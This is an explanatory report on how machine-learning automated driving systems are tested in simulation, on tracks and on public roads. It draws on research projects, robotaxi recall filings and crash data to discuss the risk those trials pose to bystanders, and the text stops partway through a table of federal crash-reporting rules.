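# Testing machine-learning vehicles on public roads: what trials reveal, and the risk to bystanders

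## What is an open-road trial, and how does it differ from simulation and track testing?

An open-road trial is the operation of an automated driving system (ADS) on public roads while its developers are still working on it. An ADS is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within set conditions. A feature that helps with steering or braking while a person remains the driver is not an ADS. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, the technical notes of the British-Japanese TIGARS project, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) define an open-road trial as one in which testers put the vehicle into the public environment and have no control over the test conditions.

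Trials usually begin with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who must watch the road and take over when the system errs. Bystanders ("third parties" in most engineering documents) are people the trial puts at risk who neither run it nor ride in the vehicle. They include a cyclist in the next lane and the driver behind, who may run into a test vehicle that brakes unnecessarily. In engineering, a mitigation is any measure that makes harm from a system failure less likely or less severe, such as a safety driver or a cap on the vehicle's speed.

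### How the system drives

Suppose a test vehicle is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, towards a delivery van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian is about to step out from behind the van.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce a stream of images and distance readings, in which the pedestrian is at first a strip of jacket next to a bumper. Software then classifies the strip as "person" and the large box beside it as "van". Next it predicts that the person may stop at the edge of the van or keep walking into the lane. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in the United States, describes software that predicts many possible paths for other road users, in scenes that can hold hundreds of objects. Finally, the system plans its own motion, in this case a hard stop, and control software turns the plan into braking and steering commands.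 Throughout, the system also estimates the vehicle's own position.

Machine learning is used mostly for classification, because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably recognize a person from pixels. Many developers now use it for prediction and planning too. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes modular systems, which keep these steps separate, from end-to-end systems, in which a learned mapping from sensor data to driving decisions replaces some or all of the steps.

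Which design is safer is still disputed. Waymo (2026) describes a mixture of the two, in which one part quickly processes combined sensor data for real-time control and a slower vision-language model (trained on images and text together) supplies hints about unusual situations. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, argued that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, since even the largest models still hallucinate and a moving car has no refresh button. Waymo competes with those rivals, so its argument deserves some skepticism. The choice of design also affects what testers can inspect. A modular system produces a list of detected objects that an engineer can check, whereas the end-to-end systems described in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving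 Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) go straight from camera images to steering, throttle and brake.

### Why nobody can check learned behaviour line by line

When an engineer writes "if the gap is shorter than the stopping distance, brake", a reviewer can check that line against the requirement. A neural network has no such line. Its source code describes how to multiply and add numbers, but its behaviour depends on the numbers themselves, often millions of them, which come from training. Bloomfield and colleagues write in their note on verification that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

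The lack of a specification is arguably worse, because a system has to be checked against something, and nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that ordinary unit tests and modular design also depend on specifications, so the problem goes beyond mathematical proof. Existing rules don't solve this problem either. ISO 26262, a central safety standard for automotive software, was meant for deterministic systems and does not fully address machine learning, according to *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026).

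In 2020, most research on proving properties of neural networks focused on pointwise robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if *f(y)* = *f(x)* for every input *y* within a chosen distance η of *x*. For example, slightly altering the pixels in a photograph of a pedestrian must not change the label. Bloomfield and colleagues could find no safety claim about a vehicle that this property would support. The choice of η is arbitrary, and differences in pixel values are a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. A proof about one photograph also covers only images close to it, and nobody can list in advance every photograph the car will take.

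Engineers have proved richer properties where they already had a full specification. The example in the TIGARS notes is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose advisories existed in a large lookup table. No such table exists for perception on a street, so a newer approach, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* builds on, uses a "perception contract" instead. For each state of the vehicle, the contract gives a set of outputs that should contain whatever the perception software reports, at least over some part of the environment. An analyst can then prove, for example, that the car stays in its lane for every output in the set. Even if the proof is rigorous, engineers still have to measure whether the set is wide enough for conditions such as a wet street at dusk.

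*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises caution with formal methods and tells developers to combine them with testing. It also warns that testing cannot be exhaustive. If eight variables describe the scene at the van (the pedestrian's speed, height, clothing and distance, the car's speed, the light, the wetness of the road and the size of the van) and each can take ten values, this one scene has 100 million versions.

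### Four places to test

Bloomfield and colleagues sort tests by how much of the setup is real. In a fully virtual test, the learned software runs on an ordinary computer with electronic input. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the real on-board hardware but feeds it artificial or simulated input. A track trial uses the real vehicle on a closed site, where the testers set most of the conditions, and an open-road trial uses the vehicle in traffic. The table summarizes their comparison.

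| Environment | Realism | Tester's control | Risk to bystanders | Repeatability | Locating faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | Modelled sensors and surroundings | Very high | None | Potentially strong | Easier, with monitoring |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real hardware, artificial input | High | Very little or none | Potentially strong | Easier, with monitoring |
| Track trial | Real input, possible surprises | Partial | Low | Weak | Harder |
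| Open-road trial | Real input, possible surprises | None over conditions | Higher, depending on mitigations | Weak | Hard |

Some of these ratings need qualification. The word "potentially" matters in the repeatability column because simulators can give different results on identical runs. Timing problems made even the virtual tests in the TIGARS team's golf-cart experiments unrepeatable. The team also calls track results "much harder" to repeat and open-road results "hard", but this is probably loose wording rather than a ranking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) rates track tests above field tests on both safety and reproducibility, though at considerable cost, and says that testers cannot recreate the environmental conditions of an earlier run.

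Unplanned events can happen both on a test track and on an open road, but the range is narrower on a track because the other road users all work for the tester. Low sun, a gust of wind or a fox can still affect a track test.

Hybrid methods combine simulation with physical testing. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car moves while its software receives a partly or fully virtual scene. Mixed-reality testing inserts virtual obstacles into live sensor data. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran matched driving tasks in simulation, in both hybrids and in the physical world, using a model car on indoor tracks. Differences in sensor data changed the driving more than differences in the car's physical response did, and the mixed-reality runs were closest to the physical ones. Driving a model car indoors is very different from driving on a street, but the result suggests that realism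 matters most in the sensor data, which is the hardest part to simulate.

*Unsettled Issues in Balancing Virtual, Closed-Course, and Public-Road Testing* (Beiker, 2019) treats as unsettled how much of each kind of test a developer needs. Under a draft UN regulation, manufacturers are expected to supply evidence from simulation, track testing and real-world trials together, according to UN News (2026). The draft, circulated by the United Nations (2026), counts as adopted unless objections come within six months.

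### One pedestrian, four tests

In the van example, suppose the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of the car. The car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. With a speed of 10 m/s, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s² (all assumed for illustration), the car stops in about 10.1 metres, nearly 2 metres short of her. If the classifier switches between "person" and "part of the van" for another half second, the car travels 8 metres before it brakes and hits her at about 24 km/h. A tester wants to know whether and when that extra delay occurs.

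In a fully virtual test, the tester specifies the whole scene, including details such as a pedestrian's grey coat and the light at dusk. The next run can move the pedestrian 10 centimetres and change nothing else, and a computer can run thousands of these variations. The log can record every intermediate value, including the frame in which the label "person" first appeared. The simplest version feeds stored images to a classifier. In closed-loop simulation, the car's braking changes what its sensors receive next. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a simulator as an essential complement to the driving software. The company reports more than 20 billion simulated miles and about 200 million miles on real roads.

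In a simulation, however, the software renders the pedestrian's coat and someone enters the braking figure, so either may differ from reality. If rendered pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones, the tester gets what Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call false confidence. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which engineers investigate a failure caused by the simulator rather than the vehicle.

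Hardware-in-the-loop testing feeds the same scene into the vehicle's own computer. The tester can then measure the processing part of the 0.3 seconds on the real processors under load, which may reveal a lag that a fast office machine had hidden. The tester still sets the scene and can replay it. In one variant, the whole car stands in a room facing a bank of monitors, so the cameras are real too. However, they are filming a screen, and because the car stays still, the test provides no information about how the tyres behave on a wet road.

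On a track, testers can stage a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The van, the car's brakes and the daylight are real, but the pedestrian is a dummy on a platform that starts moving when the car passes a mark. Surveying equipment can record the true distances independently of the car's sensors, so testers can compare when the dummy came into view with when the software registered it. They can also repeat the run under nearly the same conditions, although the sun moves and the asphalt warms up between runs. Hawkins and colleagues add that testers must still show that a controlled site resembles the place where the vehicle will operate. A more basic limit is that track tests cover only situations that someone has thought to stage.

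In an open-road trial, the tester chooses the route, the time and a speed limit, but doesn't control what pedestrians do. People may step out from behind vans twice in a week or not at all, and someone who does may be pushing a pram or may turn back halfway. The car records the encounter with the same sensors that are being tested, and there is no independent measurement of where the pedestrian stood. If the safety driver brakes first, nobody observes what the system would have done, and the tester can't decently ask the pedestrian to repeat the encounter. Unlike a simulated pedestrian or a dummy on a test track, she can also get hurt. Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers do not generally regard real-world trials alone as ethical or responsible, at least without reasonable assurance of safe performance beforehand.

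Testers can learn more from such encounters than the number of collisions. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and its partners wrote for the UK Department for Transport, recommends recording a near miss whenever a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, even if she happens to stay out of its path. Testers can then find a flaw even when the other conditions for a crash are absent, but someone has to check the recordings for people the software missed.

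### The conditions a system is meant for

Developers specify an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the driving system is meant to work. According to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, new UN rules require the manufacturer to define these conditions and allow the system to be active only within them.

An ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is designed for, but actual road conditions may differ. HORIBA MIRA therefore proposes a separate description of the place of deployment, including the specific routes, and a further term for the vehicle's surroundings at a given moment. Those surroundings may fall outside both descriptions, for example when fog rolls in halfway through a drive. On this view, a company could not test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then win approval for a route in Milton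 Keynes, because roads vary too much for results to carry over. By the same reasoning, a significant share of whole-vehicle tests should take place on the route itself, which makes some open-road testing very hard to avoid.

### Where a trial ends and a service begins

Companies that carry paying passengers in driverless vehicles usually say they run a service, even though their software keeps changing. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a review, with twelve acceptance criteria, that the company conducts before releasing safety-relevant software updates, entering new areas or introducing new vehicles. By this account, testing comes before release, and the public encounters a finished version.

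Critics of that account can argue, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues do about development in general, that a software change can require fresh evidence. Suppose a company releases a new version every week and its fleet drives two million miles a week. A fault that causes an average of one serious crash per 50 million miles would cause none in about 96 out of 100 such weeks. The company would replace the version before anyone learned much about it, and the next version might have the same fault. Approval frameworks partly reflect this problem. HORIBA MIRA wants operators to monitor vehicles in service to validate the assumptions of the original safety case, so an approved vehicle is still producing test results.

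In this report, "open-road trial" means a run with a safety driver, or an early driverless service, whose developer is still revising the driving software in response to what happens on the road. This makes the road part of the development process, whether or not the passengers pay. A software update alone doesn't make a trial, since manufacturers also send updates to ordinary cars. A fix to the seat heating, for example, doesn't count because it doesn't change how the vehicle drives.

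## What does the open road reveal that simulation and test tracks miss?

A simulator contains only what its makers thought to put into it. To include a pedestrian behind a delivery van, somebody has to supply a three-dimensional model of her body and a rule for how she walks. If nobody models the van's tail lift, the car being tested will never encounter one lowered into its lane, even over billions of simulated miles.

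Real roads can differ from the simulator in three ways. The sensor input may differ because a real camera picks up glare, blur and dirt that the rendered image lacks. Road users may behave differently from the models that represent them. And some events have never been simulated because nobody anticipated them. A track trial removes most of the difference in sensor input but not the other two differences.

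### The golf-cart experiments

Bloomfield and colleagues compared virtual and physical tests of a golf cart whose acceleration depended partly on machine learning. A neural network, YOLO, labelled the people, vehicles and other objects in the camera images. A stereo camera estimated distances from the offset between its two pictures, and lidar also measured them. The control system combined the labels and both sets of distances to set the cart's speed.

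The team wrote ordinary scenarios from the design specification and took scenarios for failures, performance limits and misuse from a safety analysis. It ran them in ViViD, a fully virtual environment, and in a laboratory. ViViD simulated the cart on a typical road, where testers could add vehicles and pedestrians or inject faults into the sensor data. In the laboratory, the real cart ran in place on rollers in front of a panel with a picture of a person or a car. The room was small, so the team scaled down the distances at which the cart should speed up, slow down or stop.

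With nothing ahead, the cart accelerated to its target speed and held it. With a car ahead, it should have slowed as the gap closed, sped up when the gap opened again, and stopped if the gap fell below a safety distance. The team found this almost impossible to test because the system seldom detected the car. The panel showed the back of a car surrounded by a lot of blank white space, and YOLO often labelled the whole panel "bed". Its output often included "car" too, but with lower confidence. It also labelled a piece of laboratory equipment "fridge". The team thought this was probably because YOLO had been trained on images with different surroundings. They suggested trimming the white space, printing a road behind the car, or deleting "bed" from the permitted labels.

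A second fault was unnecessary braking. Even when an object stood still at a safe distance, the distance estimate jumped between frames and sometimes triggered a brake command. After a single such command, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. The team proposed waiting for several brake signals in a row, which is sensible but delays braking. At ten frames per second, waiting for a third signal adds 0.2 seconds, or another 2 metres of travel in the van example, where the car had slightly less than 2 metres to spare.

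The third fault involved an obstacle in the camera's blind spot. The lidar served as a safety monitor that could override the cart when something came too close, but it either missed the obstacle or measured its distance incorrectly. The team then moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it. Even then, according to the lidar log, the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did.

None of these three faults appeared in the virtual tests. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that those tests exercised the control algorithm, which wasn't the problem. The faults came from off-the-shelf components that did not behave as the team had assumed. If engineers simulate a sensor based on an assumption about how it behaves, the simulation can't show them that the assumption is wrong.

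ViViD also couldn't run in real time. The simulated lidar was so slow at full detail that the team kept only the data within 15 degrees of straight ahead. Even a very powerful computer processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so the simulation fell further behind the longer it ran. The delays also varied between runs. The team tried to hold the lidar and the object detector to the pace of the slower one, but the overall lag remained. This undermines one of the main uses of simulation, which is to rerun old tests after a software change, because a different result may come from either the new software or the simulator's timing.

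These experiments compare virtual tests with laboratory tests, and they offer limited evidence about open roads because the cart never met any traffic. The laboratory also introduced errors of its own. It used cars printed on white board, and its shortened distances made the vision sensors less accurate than they had been at the ranges the team had designed for. The virtual tests did find a real problem, widely scattered distance estimates, which the laboratory tests also showed. The braking fault and the blind spot are harder to dismiss as laboratory errors, because the cart could have had the same faults on a street.

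### Chains, gates and smoke

Recall documents provide evidence from full-size vehicles. Manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A robotaxi recall rarely involves a trip to a garage. Waymo, for example, describes one notice as a way to tell the public about a software update it had already begun to install. These documents are useful but hardly neutral, because the companies write them about themselves and often leave the field for the cause empty.

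Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles whose software could steer them into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but does not say how many had each cause.

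A chain across a driveway is probably hard for sensors to detect because it is thin, it sags, and most of a laser beam at that height passes through air. A simulator can get this wrong by rendering the chain too clearly or by leaving chains out. The encounter could have been staged cheaply on a test track, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

Waymo told NHTSA that its own safety processes had identified these barriers as an area for improvement, and that updates were in progress, before the regulator opened its investigation in May 2024. The completed fix did not reach the whole fleet until December 26, 2024, about two years after the earliest of the sixteen collisions.

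Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a different sensor problem, caused by smoke. On June 20, 2026, an empty vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee, and the emergency crew put out cones afterward. Zoox concluded that its software might fail to detect heavy smoke and respond to it. To test for this in simulation, a developer would need simulated smoke that affects cameras and lidar as real smoke does, and would have to think of placing an unmarked fire scene behind it.

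### Road users who depart from the model

The other cars in a simulation may repeat recorded movements, follow hand-written rules, or be controlled by a model trained on traffic data. All three methods can miss behaviour that the test vehicle provokes. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes how, one evening that April, a Waymo car pulled over in a coned-off area by a ramp onto Highway 101. Other vehicles followed it in, some with human drivers and some without. The only way out was the freeway, and Waymo at that time used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver. Six robotaxis got stuck, and staff needed up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

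The human drivers apparently took the car in front as evidence that the road was open. This cannot happen in a simulator whose traffic ignores the test vehicle. A simulator with responsive traffic could produce it only if its drivers sometimes followed a car past a row of cones, which most programmers would consider a bug.

Other failures involved much more ordinary behaviour. According to a defect summary reproduced in Car Complaint Data's *Recall 25E029000* (2025), Zoox vehicles could mispredict a car that approached slowly from the side and then stopped. Drivers do this when they edge out of a driveway. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) lists 270 affected vehicles.

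Lane changes are difficult to simulate because whether a gap is big enough depends partly on how the driver behind reacts. A simulator whose drivers always brake to make room will make a bad merge look safe. Avride, a company that tests its cars with an operator on board, recalled the software on 223 of them in August 2026. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes cars that could merge or veer towards a vehicle in the next lane without leaving it enough room. NHTSA had opened an investigation over 21 incidents that Avride reported between December 2025 and April 2026. According to Avride, the cause was that its system could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence".

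Sometimes the order of events causes a failure, even though each part of the scene is easy to simulate. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Human drivers know that a signal to stop still applies when passing traffic hides the officer. Waymo finished updating its software for such cases on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

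Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a similar but more alarming weakness. On rare occasions, a stopped Zoox vehicle could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. In both cases, a person drops out of a stationary car's view and the car then starts moving. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a comparable problem, in which cars stopped for school buses and then set off too soon.

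### Events that nobody listed

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight along the middle turn lane. The pickup's trailing wheels pointed to one side, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup.

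Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured no one. Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that neither car had riders on board. He blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. This is plausible, because vehicles generally go where they point and towed vehicles generally swing back into line. The pickup did neither, so a prediction that would almost always be right in other cases stayed wrong throughout the tow.

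Driving on the open road showed the engineers that they needed to test for the pickup. Once they knew about it, they could simulate one or tow one around a test track. The update began to reach the fleet nine days after the collisions.

Waymo calls such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare, and it's probably right. But the second collision shows that a rare encounter can do more harm to a fleet than its rarity suggests. Both Waymo cars had the same flaw, so both could misjudge the same truck, whereas a human driver may well judge an odd vehicle correctly even if the previous driver didn't.

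Rare events can also arise from a combination of ordinary conditions. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over slowly in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that were all necessary for the collision. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception software had given it a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else near it would have made the car steer clear.

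Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds in one encounter out of a hundred and that they are independent. All four then coincide once in 100 million encounters. A tester who changes one condition at a time would never see the failure. But the conditions surely tend to occur together, since a badly mapped alley can contain a whole row of poles, so all four could coincide far more often than they would if they were independent.

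### Failures on hazards that everyone knew about

Developers learn about common hazards as well as rare events from testing on public roads. Some of the most serious cases of 2026 involved hazards covered in ordinary driving lessons.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going. Floodwater from Salado Creek in San Antonio swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, as WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports from the local newspaper. The fault was in how the car responded to the water it had detected. Another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on April 4. Waymo immediately stopped its cars from driving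 at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, shrinking their operational design domain while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

Freeway construction is an even clearer case. Baron writes in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that when Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The company had named both hazards before its first paying passenger rode on a freeway.

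Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the construction zone, prioritized avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. The company restricted its freeway driving, changed the software and began to resume freeway service on June 25. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that such zones are a daily feature of American freeways, and that a service unable to detect them reliably was not ready.

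The fix did not prevent further incidents. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's complaint that these incidents followed corrective actions for the events in May. Waymo's own filing, as AutoSpies summarizes it, lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury.

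Waymo presumably tested the June software in simulation before releasing it. If so, the simulated closures must have differed from some real ones in a way that mattered. The update may still have helped, since the fleet may have handled thousands of other closures correctly during the same weeks. Without knowing how many, nobody outside the company can work out how much the failure rate fell.

### How much of the danger is still unseen?

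A simple model can show how quickly road miles uncover hazards. Suppose hazard type *i* turns up at random, on average *r*ᵢ times per mile. The probability that it has not turned up after *m* miles is exp(−*r*ᵢ*m*). If it has not, it still threatens the fleet at its full rate *r*ᵢ. Adding this up over all types gives the expected risk per mile from hazards that nobody has met yet:

*U*(*m*) = Σ *r*ᵢ exp(−*r*ᵢ*m*)

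One imaginary city has 10 types of hazard, each occurring once per million miles, and another has 1,000 types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Both add up to one event per 100,000 miles, so the two cities are equally dangerous at the start. The table shows the share of that danger that comes from types not yet seen.

| Miles driven | 10 fairly common types | 1,000 rare types |
|---|---|---|
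| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 9 million | 0.01% | 91% |
| 170 million | practically 0% | 18% |

Real vehicles have driven the mileages in the lower rows. Permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly, although dozens of companies held permits and they did not all run the same software. TNW puts Waymo's total at more than 170 million autonomous miles. Reducing the unseen share to 10% takes 2.3 million miles in the city with common hazards, or about three months at California's rate. In the other city it takes 230 million miles, or more than 25 years at the same rate.

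A developer does not know which city it is driving in, but it can get a clue from the record of events. After a million miles, both cities will have produced about ten events. In the city with common hazards, the ten events will fall into about six types, because some types will have occurred more than once. In the other city, nearly all ten will be of different types. The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ *r*ᵢ*m* exp(−*r*ᵢ*m*), which equals *m* times *U*(*m*). Dividing the number of types seen once by the miles driven therefore gives an estimate of the unseen risk, called the Good–Turing estimate. If nearly all of a fleet's incidents are of new types, most of the risk probably comes from types it has not yet encountered.

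The recalls contain some of each. Zoox said its fire scene was the only such event it had experienced, whereas Waymo's vehicles had sixteen collisions with chains and gates. But recalls are a poor sample for this purpose, because a company files one only for what it or the regulator considers a safety defect.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a type. Waymo's 24 cases involving closed freeway lanes could be one type or several, such as missed ramp signs, gaps between cones and conflicts with other hazards. The choice affects how experienced a fleet looks, because narrow categories make almost every event look new. A reasonable test is whether one fix works for all the cases. The problem returned in the autumn, which suggests that "construction zones" was too broad a category.

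The model is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that a hazard is discovered the first time it occurs, but engineers also have to recognize it. According to Avride, updates it released between January and March 2026 had fixed its lane-change fault, but its safety team did not identify the fault as a pattern until August. The model also keeps the rates fixed, although a company that moves from city streets to freeways starts with almost no experience of the hazards found only on freeways. Finally, it gives all hazards equal weight, whether they result in a scraped pole or an injured cyclist.

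The same formula applies to simulated miles, but they count only towards hazards that the simulator can produce. A hazard that occurs on average once every 100 million miles on real roads would come up about 200 times in Waymo's 20 billion simulated miles if the simulator included it, and otherwise never.

The argument for road trials is therefore weaker than it first appears. Trials quickly uncover hazards that are few and common, but competent engineers could probably have listed most of those beforehand. If hazards are many and rare, nobody can list them in advance, and trials are slow to find them too. In the second city, the first million miles expose bystanders to ten dangerous events, and perfectly fixing every hazard behind those events would reduce the remaining risk by 1%.

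### Simulators built from recorded drives

Defenders of simulation can answer that much of this describes an older kind of simulator, in which people build every object by hand. Newer simulators use camera and lidar data from a real drive to reconstruct the street in three dimensions, then calculate what the sensors would have recorded if the car had been a metre further left or a cyclist had been in the next lane. Generative models learn from large numbers of recorded drives and produce new scenes, such as the same street in snow. On this view, the simulator is no longer limited to what engineers thought to model, because the fleet's cameras have recorded tail lifts and chains without anyone having to list them.

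This addresses the sensor gap well. The mixed-reality runs by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, which came closest to physical driving, also support it. But that method needs a moving physical car, so the result doesn't apply directly to a fully virtual street.

Simply replaying a recorded drive in simulation cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the test car had behaved differently, because they were reacting to what it did that day. A model trained on traffic recordings can generate new reactions, but these will be most reliable for situations that are common in the recordings, and few recordings are likely to show drivers following an empty robotaxi past a row of cones.

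How much simulation helps with unlisted events depends on whether a car has already encountered something similar. Engineers can turn a recording of the towed pickup into a thousand variations with other angles, speeds and lanes, so the fleet needs to encounter that hazard only once, but that first encounter still happens on a public road. A generative model might in principle combine a tow truck, a turned wheel and the wrong lane before any camera has recorded them together, but someone has to check that the result is physically right. A generated flood can look realistic even though its depth and current are made up, and the outcome in San Antonio depended on whether the car could cross the water.

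In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into floods and construction zones and moved off after losing sight of a police officer, despite the company's 20 billion simulated miles. These failures are reason to doubt any claim that simulation can now replace road testing. They are much weaker evidence of how good the simulators are, because recalls show only the failures that got through, and outsiders cannot count the ones that simulation caught before release. A recall also doesn't always mean that the simulator missed something. Engineers may have simulated a flooded road, watched the car slow down without stopping, and judged that to be good enough.

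A developer could measure the gap between simulation and the road. For each failure on the road, engineers would check whether the simulator, as it stood the day before, could have produced the same failure without a new object or rule. If the share of failures it could have produced rose from year to year, the gap would be closing.

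## How dangerous have trials been to people outside the vehicle, and how would we know?

Nobody can say how many bystanders open-road trials injure per mile. Companies in the United States must report many of their crashes to the federal government, but not how far their vehicles drive, and the published reports often don't show who got hurt. The best-known case is from 2018, when a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators can learn a lot about what went wrong from one death, but it is weak evidence of how often such deaths will happen.

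### What to count

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, and both numbers must come from the same driving. If the count includes crashes involving cars with safety drivers but the mileage covers only driverless trips, the rate will be too high. The opposite mistake makes a fleet look safer than it is.

In a total crash count, scraping a pole at 1 mph counts the same as killing a cyclist, so analysts usually calculate separate rates for crashes with any injury, an airbag deployment, a serious injury or a death. The worst outcomes matter most, but they are so rare that a small fleet may drive for years without having enough of them to estimate a rate.

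Total injuries can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose human drivers on certain streets injure ten people over some distance: six in their own cars, three in other vehicles and one on foot. An automated fleet covers the same distance and injures two people in each group. Total injuries fall by 40%, but pedestrian injuries double. Part of the fall can occur without any improvement in driving, because a robotaxi on its way to a pickup is empty, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be injured. To measure the risk to bystanders, analysts therefore have to count pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles separately from the robotaxi's occupants.

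Excluding crashes blamed on the other driver can also hide a risk. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, describe a Waymo study of the company's first million driverless miles, in which 55% of the crashes happened while the Waymo car was stationary. They take this to mean that the other driver was at fault. That is often right, but a car that stops in a moving lane for no good reason can contribute to a crash even though it is stationary when another driver hits it from behind. A count of all crashes, regardless of fault, includes those in which that driver is injured.

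Finally, the human benchmark has to come from similar roads. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and almost no pedestrians, so a national average that includes freeways is a poor standard for a robotaxi that drives downtown. The human and robotaxi figures should also use the same definition of a crash. Most human figures come from police reports, and people who back into a pole rarely call the police, but a test fleet may have to report the same crash.

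Chen and Shladover controlled for location by comparing three kinds of driving within San Francisco, excluding freeways: human-driven Uber trips from 2020, test cars with safety drivers, and driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise. The test cars had almost the same number of crashes per million miles as the Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had fewer, and Cruise's had more. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to say whether the systems were safer or less safe than people.

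This is mildly reassuring about supervised trials. However, the rate measures the system and the safety driver together, so it doesn't show how often the driver prevented a crash. The figures for human drivers also come from a pandemic year with unusual traffic. The study compares crashes of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about the risk to pedestrians.

### The federal crash reports

The main national source is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It applies only to companies that the agency names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed at the same time while a human driver stays responsible. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash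 began until it ended.

The table shows which crashes a company has to report under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025.

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Within five days | Within five days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
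| Airbag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
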